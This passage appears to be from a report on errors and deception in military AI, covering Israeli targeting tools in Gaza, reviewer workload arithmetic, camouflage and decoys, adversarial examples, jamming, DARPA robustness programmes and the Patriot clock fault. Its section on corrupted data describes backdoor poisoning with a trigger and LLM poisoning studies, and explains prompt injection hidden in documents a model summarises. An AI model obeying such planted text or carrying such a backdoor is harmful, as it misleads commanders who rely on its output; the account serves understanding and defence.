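For Gospel, the accounts from the IDF and the journalists give no error rate of any kind.

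### The denial, and what later reporting found

The IDF rejected the main claims at once. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer account, published later and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that neither tool can be the sole basis for a target. It said an analyst must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The account gives no review times or error rates.

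The claim that Lavender makes no predictions is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that it scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with staff choosing the threshold. He didn't name the tool, and he stressed that people make the decisions.

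The IDF's account of its rules may well be accurate. The dispute is mostly about whether units followed them, and later reporting on this is mixed. According to The Washington Post, vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and at the start of the war it reduced this to one. But a soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

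Kingsley reports similar variation. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF told the newspaper that relying on a listing alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) also describes a 20-second review for what it calls a "time constrained target". It says Israel routinely runs its systems at confidence levels as low as 80%. If the scores are well calibrated, one in five people who score exactly 80% is not a legitimate target.

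*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) takes the opposite view in a footnote, which calls the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and attributes the outcomes to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Washington Post investigation it cites supports it on the usual range of review times but also describes strikes with no corroboration, so the footnote's conclusion is too strong for its evidence.

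Practice most likely differed between units and from week to week. Several anonymous sources in three news investigations describe minimal checks, although the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Even +972 Magazine's sources disagree about the timing. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others dated the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. Without the IDF's records, outsiders can't work out how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

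### How much time each check can get

The average time available for each target is simple to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 / targets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each spend eight hours a day checking targets. If the software proposes 400 targets a day and one person checks each, reviewers have 24 minutes per target. With 1,000 targets, the number that US forces struck on the first day in Iran, they have just under ten minutes. If an update raises the number to 4,000, they have 2.4 minutes, and a rule that two people must check every target independently cuts this to 1.2 minutes per person.

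Poor precision also uses up reviewers' time. At 24 minutes per case, the 20 reviewers would need 31 days to check the 12,400 people program A flagged. They would need a week and a half at most to check the 3,000 program B flagged, and they would find the same number of combatants.

A rough calculation for Israel suggests that a staff shortage can't fully explain a 20-second check. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the IDF's "target factory" early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 working hours a day between them. On 2 November 2023, the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 450 a day. That allows more than five hours of staff time for each target struck.

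The real figure was certainly lower, because some of the soldiers did other work and the software proposed targets that nobody struck. But even if only a third of the soldiers checked targets and the software proposed five for every one struck, the average would still be about 20 minutes. The officer who described the 20-second check gave a different reason for it. He said his colleagues had come to trust the system because it was usually right. Infantry divisions may also have had far fewer analysts per target than the central factory.

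### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 raises the same question about human attention. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. The Iraq cell dealt with urgent targets, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history.

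Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one of the development exercises. The team deliberately left operational details of Maven out of the study, so readers can't check how the corps measured performance. The comparison is about efficiency and includes no error rate. The corps also fired at practice targets, so nobody was killed by a wrong choice.

If the two cells handled the same number of targets, the newer one spent about a hundredth of the human labour on each. It didn't necessarily do only a hundredth of the checking, because staff without Maven also had to collect data, match weapons to targets and pass requests along by hand. Probasco points out that this manual process creates errors of its own. Automating it can prevent some of them, such as mistyped coordinates. To compare the checking, we would need to know how many of the 2,000 staff were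 examining evidence, and the study doesn't give that number.

Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people had to make them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That could be enough time to reject a target that is obviously a tractor, but hardly enough to find out who lives in a house.

### Does faster software leave more time for checking?

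Supporters of these tools argue that software should handle the searching so that people have time to think, and the IDF makes this case for Gospel and Lavender. Some of the time savings seem real. A former Israeli officer told The Washington Post that image recognition cut a week's work to 30 minutes when analysts searched satellite pictures for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that finding enemy weapons faster would shorten a war and reduce casualties.

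The 20 reviewers have 9,600 minutes a day, or 2.4 minutes for each of 4,000 proposed targets. If 3,600 of the targets are easy and take one minute each, the other 400 can get 15 minutes each. But this works only if someone can tell which cases are hard, and some hard cases look easy, such as when a militant's phone is in his brother's pocket.

In Gaza, the IDF seems to have spent more time on targets of greater military importance. Kingsley reports that elite units got more time to find senior commanders, while most units had very little time to build long lists of low-ranking militants. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended this, saying a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time. Yet junior militants are probably harder to identify. Another officer said Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

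Less work could plausibly also mean fewer mistakes by tired analysts late in a shift, but none of the investigations measured fatigue, and an analyst who checks dozens of names a day may get tired in a different way. One Israeli officer made a related argument about emotion, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The case against speed is that armies use it to strike more targets. Aviv Kohavi, the Israeli chief of staff until 2023, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. That is about 700 times as many, though Kohavi championed the technology and was boasting about it. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington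 Post that Israel had run low on prepared targets and that new ones from Gospel let the campaign continue without a break.

There is also direct evidence of pressure to produce more targets. Five officers told The New York Times that commanders encouraged many of them to propose a set number of targets each day. An officer told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, although the same tools could in theory have made it more precise.

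This evidence is strong on what happened in Gaza but weaker on whether software caused it. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, before the old target bank ran out, the Israeli leadership authorised strikes on even the lowest-ranking militants and let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Commanders had already decided to hit far more targets, and the software helped them keep doing so. One officer said the mass strikes on junior militants stopped mainly to save bombs, so the limit had become the supply of ammunition rather than of targets.

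An army that wants to keep the time it saves could set a minimum time for each check and let the number of strikes vary. If 20 reviewers each worked eight hours a day and spent at least 30 minutes on each check, no more than 320 proposed targets could go forward in a day, however many the software produced. A fixed daily ceiling is riskier. On 8 October 2023, the Israeli command capped the number of civilians its strikes could endanger at 500 a day, then removed the cap two days later. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US Army's academy at West Point, told The New York Times that officers might have read the 500 as a quota to fill.

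## How do opponents deceive military AI?

Snow, old records and a low base rate cause errors without anyone's help. An opponent can also cause them on purpose. Take the rocket launcher beside the bridge again. Its owners want the enemy's software to miss it, or to spend a missile on something else, and they can attack at five points:

- The scene. They paint the truck, hang a net over it or park a plywood launcher nearby.
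- The signal. They drown out or imitate the radio signals that tell a drone where it is and what its pilot wants.
- The model's input. They fix a specially computed pattern to the roof, and the model returns "school bus". The picture is then an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered deliberately so that a trained model misclassifies it.
- The training data. Months earlier, they slipped pictures of launchers with the label "bus" into the collection from which the model learned. This is data poisoning.
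- The text. They plant a report that the launcher has left, and a language model repeats it in the commander's morning summary.

Armies in Ukraine routinely disguise vehicles and jam signals. The public evidence on patterns computed to fool AI models, poisoned data and planted text comes from experiments.

### Paint, tyres and decoys

A recognition model links labels to colours, textures and outlines in its training pictures. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion would be obvious cues for a model that detects Russian vehicles. An army can cause false negatives by removing such cues from a real truck, or false positives by putting them on a fake one.

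Decoys don't have to be very good, because they lower the base rate, which is the share of real targets among the objects the software classifies. Suppose an army has 10 launchers and 40 decoys, and the enemy's software flags nine of the launchers and half of the decoys. Nine of the 29 flagged objects are real, so precision is 31%. If the enemy fires one missile at each flagged object, it fires 20 missiles at decoys.

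In 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once tyres cover its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Her remark is good evidence that tyres can confuse vision models, but she gave no error rate, and it doesn't show that tyres ever saved a bomber. RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

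In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks with the newest disguise, white zebra stripes over their dark green paint. Ukraine had increased its drone attacks on such trucks, up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Some of these attacks used the Hornet, an American drone that reportedly costs $6,000. An operator picks an object, which software may have flagged, and the Hornet then dives on it by itself.

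Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes painted on Russian trucks may work better than many people realise, because the trucks no longer resemble the pictures the AI was trained on. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukraine would retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, Russia would change the paint, and the process would repeat. A truck with black and white swirls had already appeared.

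There are several reasons to doubt that striped paint protects Russian trucks from AI-enabled drones. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, points out that people can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Ukraine could also train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, notes in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, that thermal cameras register engine heat, which paint may not change. She adds that a model trained too heavily on stripes might flag civilian vans with a similar logo. Even a Russian blogger writing about the paint thought it unlikely to work on modern software. Nobody outside the two armies can tell whether it works without hit rates for striped and plain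 trucks.

The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets in Ukraine, which is the closest thing we have to a figure. His estimate doesn't separate types of camouflage or compare automatic targeting with a human pilot looking for the same targets.

There is much less evidence of deception in the 2026 Iran war. The strike on the Minab school, the war's best-documented error, apparently resulted from an old record, not an Iranian trick. An outsider would need the damage assessments to find out how many of the 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours were decoys.

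### Eight marines and a robot

The best-known story about fooling military AI comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst and Army veteran. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect approaching people. According to Business Insider, a team of marines spent six days helping the engineers train the system, then made up a game in which they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and eight marines tried to touch it without being detected.

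According to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, the robot failed to detect any of eight marines because it had learned to detect people walking, and they didn't look like people walking. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches stripped from a fir tree.

This is another case of distribution shift, but here the marines caused it. A human guard who had never seen a marine somersault would still have raised the alarm, because a guard knows that a laughing box or a walking tree has a person inside.

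The story is an anecdote about one early system, with no error rates and no second trial. The marines had also spent six days in front of the sensor and knew exactly what it had learned, an advantage few enemies get. Still, they beat it in a day without a computer. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies the project as DARPA's Squad X. The system was meant to help infantry squads notice what was around them, so missing people who approach in an odd way is a serious fault.

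### Jamming, spoofing and drones that fly on alone

Jamming works because the satellite signal a drone uses to navigate is weak when it reaches the drone. Radio power falls with the square of the distance. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away and a jammer may be 20 kilometres away, so each watt from the jammer arrives about a million times stronger than a watt from the satellite.

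Spoofing replaces a satellite navigation signal with a false one. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If a false signal makes one of them seem a millionth of a second late, the calculated distance to that satellite is wrong by 300 metres. A drone's recognition model can then identify a launcher correctly, but the drone can report it on the wrong side of a river.

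Jamming brings down at least half of small attack drones in Ukraine before they reach their targets, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of a Forbes article (*Forbes*, 2025). It has also disrupted drones from American companies there. Armies have found two main ways to counter jamming.

Drones can avoid radio jamming by trailing an optical fibre, which replaces the radio link. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

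The other is automatic guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software stores its image, finds it again in each new frame and steers towards it. If the link to the pilot fails, the drone keeps steering towards the target. Interest in this technique was growing on both sides by mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), which says Ukraine pursued it because Russian jamming kept its drones from reaching their targets. The Lupynis, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, steers itself for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

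VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka, where Russian drone operators had moved in. Jamming brought down the first two pilots' ordinary drones. A third pilot flew a Bumblebee, a drone with automatic guidance, and locked it onto a warehouse wall. The drone lost contact with him near the ground but still hit the wall. By spring 2025, according to the maker's documents, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions.

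A drone can lose its link without enemy interference. A Ukrainian analyst and former pilot quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* says that a steep dive can turn the Hornet's antenna away from its satellite. Automatic guidance helps in that case too.

Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that by November 2025, Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and put some of them in thousands of drones.

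Reports conflict on how well automatic guidance works. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that preliminary results from one brigade showed its hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. But a National Guard commander who goes by "Michael" disputed developers' claims of an 80% hit rate. He told Forbes that his unit had tried automatic guidance a couple of times with inconclusive results, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. Both men could be reporting honestly, since software that hits 80% of the targets it locks onto, but can lock onto only half, hits 40% overall. Neither account is strong evidence, because Azhnyuk sells the product and Michael tested it only a few times.

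Cameras can replace satellite navigation as well. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. American Tomahawk missiles already used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

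A drone that steers by camera is hard to jam, but it depends much more on how things look, which helps to explain why Russia began using paint as a disguise. If a disguise fools the drone, the mistake is also harder to correct. A pilot with a working link can notice in the last seconds that a truck is plywood and turn the drone away, but nobody can do this after the link fails.

### Patterns computed to defeat a model

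An adversarial example exploits how a model calculates its output, so it can look almost unchanged to a person, whereas camouflage makes an object look different to everyone.

The clear desert picture in the earlier example scored 9 for launcher and 6 for tank, a lead of 3. Suppose the picture has 50,000 pixels, and making any one of them 1% lighter or darker moves the lead by 0.0001. Randomly lightening or darkening every pixel by 1% typically shifts the lead by about 0.02, because the changes mostly cancel out. But an attacker who knows the model can lighten or darken each pixel according to which change lowers the launcher's lead. The shifts then add up to 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5, which puts launcher 2 points behind tank, and the model returns "tank". A person would hardly notice the difference between the two pictures. Real networks are more complicated than this simple sum, but many behave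 much like it when the changes are very small.

An opponent in the field cannot adjust every pixel in an enemy's camera image, so a physical attack makes large changes to a small area. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a sticker designed with knowledge of the model might make the model classify a tank as a school bus. In an experiment that DARPA (2019) cites, alterations to a stop sign made software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though any driver would still have recognized the stop sign.

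A battlefield is harder for the attacker in four ways.

Fine patterns meant to deceive a camera lose their detail with distance. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and its image is 1,920 pixels wide, a 30-centimetre sticker appears about 29 pixels wide from 10 metres away. From 500 metres, the sticker is about half a pixel wide and a whole seven-metre truck is only 13, so a fine pattern blurs into a single shade. Zooming in or flying closer restores the detail, but the attacker has to design a pattern that works at the distance where the software makes its decision. Narrow zebra stripes probably do little against a distant wide-angle camera.

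A flat sticker meant to fool a drone's AI may fail in the field because the drone can approach from a side the sticker doesn't face. Mud, rain and shadow also change the sticker's colours, and the attacker usually doesn't know the model they are trying to fool. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the AI's inner workings.

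An enemy can sometimes study a model by recovering it from a crashed drone. In July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо. Куди йде автономність дронів* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module with unencrypted recognition software in the drone. Russian specialists have also taken apart a damaged Bumblebee drone. The enemy may be able to copy the software from any drone that crashes without burning. Encryption and frequent retraining make the copy less useful.

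Even so, DARPA's undated *SABER* page says that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the risks to AI in the field are therefore "largely unknown". This statement covers stickers, data poisoning and the theft of models, but not ordinary camouflage. Zebra paint is probably ordinary camouflage, since there is no sign that anyone computed the stripes from a model.

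### Corrupted training data and planted text

Data poisoning works because a model learns only from its training data. Suppose someone adds pictures of launchers with a small red square on the roof, all labeled "bus". The model may learn that a red square means "bus" and otherwise work normally. A standard accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because none of the test pictures has a red square.

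To tamper with training data, an enemy needs access to it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukrainian companies can gather training pictures from their own battlefield operations or from social media, where anyone, including Russia, can post. Frequent retraining is the usual way to help a model handle changes such as snow and new paint, but each round gives the enemy another chance to insert bad data. Developers can limit the risk by recording where every picture came from and having a person check a sample of the labels.

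Experiments with language models suggest that poisoning may not take much data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models had been trained on far more text. But gibberish is harmless and easy to notice, and the experiment didn't test how many poisoned images it would take to make a drone miss a launcher.

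Opponents can also deceive a language model while it is in use by hiding commands in the documents it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. This can work because a document and the user's instructions both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably marks which parts the model should obey. For example, a sentence hidden in a captured document can make the model leave a certain unit out of its summary.

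Plain lies may be enough to deceive a military language model. In the WARBENCH tests, contradictory reports damaged the models' plans more than missing text did. An opponent could also publish one false story on ten websites. A model that counts them as ten sources makes the same mistake as the software that counted one rumour twice. A staff officer can look up who runs the sites, but only if the summary still lists them. Planted text does not seem to have misled a military language model in any publicly known wartime case, though a successful deception might never become public.

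### Don't decoys fool people too?

Decoys and disguises fool people too, and armies used them long before computers. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised the Royal Navy's dazzle paint in 1917 so that German submariners would misjudge a ship's course and speed. If plywood launchers fool both people and software, the case against AI depends on which of them makes more mistakes, and on which disguises, rather than on the mere existence of decoys.

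Software is easier to fool than people are when an object looks unlike anything in the training data but common sense is enough to identify it. Examples include trucks painted with zebra stripes, bombers covered with tyres, and people giggling inside a box. An analyst who sees a striped truck in a Russian convoy can tell what it is without a thousand labelled examples.

Software has the advantage over people when the clues are faint, brief or buried among many pictures. It can check every frame without getting tired, and it can use heat data that an ordinary camera doesn't record. Azhnyuk's company says its software can keep tracking a vehicle that drives through shadow or a soldier under trees. CSIS argues that automatic recognition can help against camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye. No public trial has compared software and people on the same disguised targets, so this division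 of strengths is a reasonable guess from scattered cases.

Copies of the same recognition model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a new decoy has a 30% chance of fooling any one analyst and a 30% chance of fooling the model. If 100 analysts judge it independently, about 30 will be wrong. If 100 drones carry the model and get a similar view, there is a 30% chance that nearly all will be wrong and a 70% chance that hardly any will. The average number of errors is the same, but an enemy who finds a disguise that works can use it against the whole fleet.

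Shared software also makes double-checking less effective. Two independent analysts would both fall for the decoy only 9% of the time, but a second copy of the same model would catch almost none of the first copy's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Real analysts aren't fully independent either, since they share manuals and teachers and hear each other's opinions. Still, their mistakes probably overlap less than those of identical programs.

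Running copies of the same model on every drone also helps the defender. Once engineers have fixed the model, they can send the correction to all of them overnight, while an army might need months to retrain all its analysts. It is therefore important to notice the deception quickly. This can be hard, because a missile strike on a plywood decoy looks like a success until someone examines the wreckage, and there is no record of a truck that a drone never flagged.

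### What defences achieve

Adding different sensors is the most obvious defence, because a disguise then has to fool all of them. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian officials say one of their drone systems tells decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat, but the report gives no error rate.

The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the software combines them. Suppose that stripes hide a truck from the camera 50% of the time and from the heat sensor 10% of the time, and that these failures are independent. If the software flags anything that either sensor detects, it misses 5% of striped trucks. If it requires both sensors to detect the truck, it misses 55%. Requiring both works better against decoys. If a plywood launcher fools the camera 80% of the time and the heat sensor 10% of the time, again independently, the software flags 82% of decoys when either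 sensor is enough and 8% when both are required. An army therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about missing real targets or flagging decoys, and the enemy can adapt to its choice.

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered pictures, with the right labels, to the training data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) measured its effect on small pictures of things such as planes and cats. An ordinary model classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 3.5% under an attack that changed each pixel by at most about 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87%. These results are little evidence of how well the method works against other kinds of attack, such as stickers or zebra paint.

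DARPA announced its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 to find defences that work against broad classes of attack. According to the agency's *GARD* page, existing defences tend to stop only particular attacks, and no full theory explains why models are vulnerable. The programme's researchers, from IBM, MITRE, Google and elsewhere, published four resources. Armory is a virtual test bed for trying defences against known attacks, and researchers can change the scenario to see whether a result holds up (DARPA, 2021). The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well printed patches work in the real world. Google contributed a collection of sample defences for practice.

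GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024, and DARPA passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but he gave no figures for how much they reduce errors in a military system. The program's main public result is a better way to test defences.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a program that is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA opened the program to proposals in 2025 and plans four stages of exercises over 24 months, with each exercise lasting at least a week. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, such as cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicle and ordinary and thermal cameras on the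 drone. It may also use hacking or electronic warfare to reach the AI, and DARPA intends to test poisoned data.

DARPA will vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none, which is the most useful part of the design. This would show how much of the danger seen in laboratories remains when the enemy has to guess how the model works. The exercises also measure how attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions, which matters more than the model's score. The programme does not cover strengthening the systems under attack, although the red team will pass on what it finds.

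The public may never see the results, because participants in the exercises need at least a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. These restrictions are understandable, since a list of working attacks would help an enemy. But they leave the public and buyers in allied countries with little besides the makers' assurances.

An army can copy the marines without a research programme. It can give a squad some paint, a few cardboard boxes and one day with each new version of a system, then count how often the software misses them. Even if the software catches 20 attempts out of 20, the true success rate of such tricks could still be as high as 14%, and the test doesn't cover tricks the squad didn't think of.

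## How do software faults reach the battlefield?

Military software can also fail when its sensors work and nobody is trying to fool it. On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and no Patriot missiles were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles. The 1991 version followed rules written by programmers, so investigators could trace the failure to particular instructions in the code.

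### A clock that ran slow

When a Patriot radar picks up something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If an object turns up there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time since the radar last detected it.

The computer counted tenths of a second from its last restart and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where one tenth has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal (0.333...). Patriot's 24-bit register cut the digits off, which made the stored value about 0.000000095 too small. *The Patriot Missile Failure* works out the error after 100 hours:

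100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud flies more than half a kilometre in that time. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, calculated how far the search window would move. These are some of the figures from GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992):

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
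| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that Patriot can't track a Scud once the window of sky it searches for the missile has shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours, and at that rate a battery would reach the limit after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, which makes the shift about 250%, so the computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

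Rounding alone doesn't explain this. The computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. If the recorded times of both pulses are too small by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

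Skeel found that programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles had written a more accurate time conversion but put it in only some of the about half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The timing flaw had been harmless before this incomplete change, but now the software could subtract a slow time from an accurate one, which put the full 0.34-second error into the prediction.

### Why the fix came a day late

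Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to 1,500 mph, and to move every few hours so the enemy couldn't find it. In the Gulf it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at 3,750 mph.

The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it didn't say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials told GAO that the delay was due to the time needed to arrange flights and trucks in wartime.

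Crews could have avoided the problem without the new software by restarting the computer, which set the clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have put a battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. Nobody ordered crews to do this. Officials assumed that no crew ran the system long enough for the problem to occur, and they never used the Israeli data to calculate the 20-hour limit.

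The Army also had little data of its own. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders could shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their recordings exposed the fault.

A working clock might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

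### Three theories of military accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will inevitably have accidents, which he called normal accidents. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event triggers the next before anyone can step in. Tightly coupled systems need firm central control, but complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, and organisations struggle to provide both.

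Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They think good practice can prevent most accidents even with dangerous technology, citing nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Their crews defer to whoever knows most about a problem, study their small mistakes and pass authority up or down as needed.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) thinks both groups start too late, after the armed forces have received the software. He looks at how they buy and develop it. US military projects have mostly used the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements and a contractor then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in sequence. Operators first try it near the end. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage.

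He describes three pathways from this method to accidents:

- Poor interfaces. Programmers who rarely meet users build displays and controls that are easy to misread or set wrongly. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Ding that an insect landing on an early Patriot control panel could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel, so it issued it to soldiers anyway.
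- Undiscovered hazards. Developers don't know how operators will use the system, so they never test that use. The 100-hour run at Dhahran is an example.
- Known hazards found too late to fix. Testers find a fault, but by then a redesign would cost too much or take too long.

Ding argues that neither of the older theories explains Dhahran. Specialists understood the fault and had a remedy, so the failure did not come from an unforeseeable interaction. He also says the Army couldn't have prevented it by improving its culture and structure. That goes too far, because an organisation with the habits of a good submarine crew would have attached the recorders, asked what "very long" meant and restarted the computer. Ding says the Army did not give the upgrade priority, but GAO's dates show that the Project Office released it five days after the data arrived. It then took ten days to reach Dhahran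 because of logistics.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Mistaken attacks like these on one's own or allied forces are called fratricide.

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The display at a Patriot missile battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers a coded radio signal. They got no reply and fired.

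The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The rules in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit showed no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about the air traffic around them.

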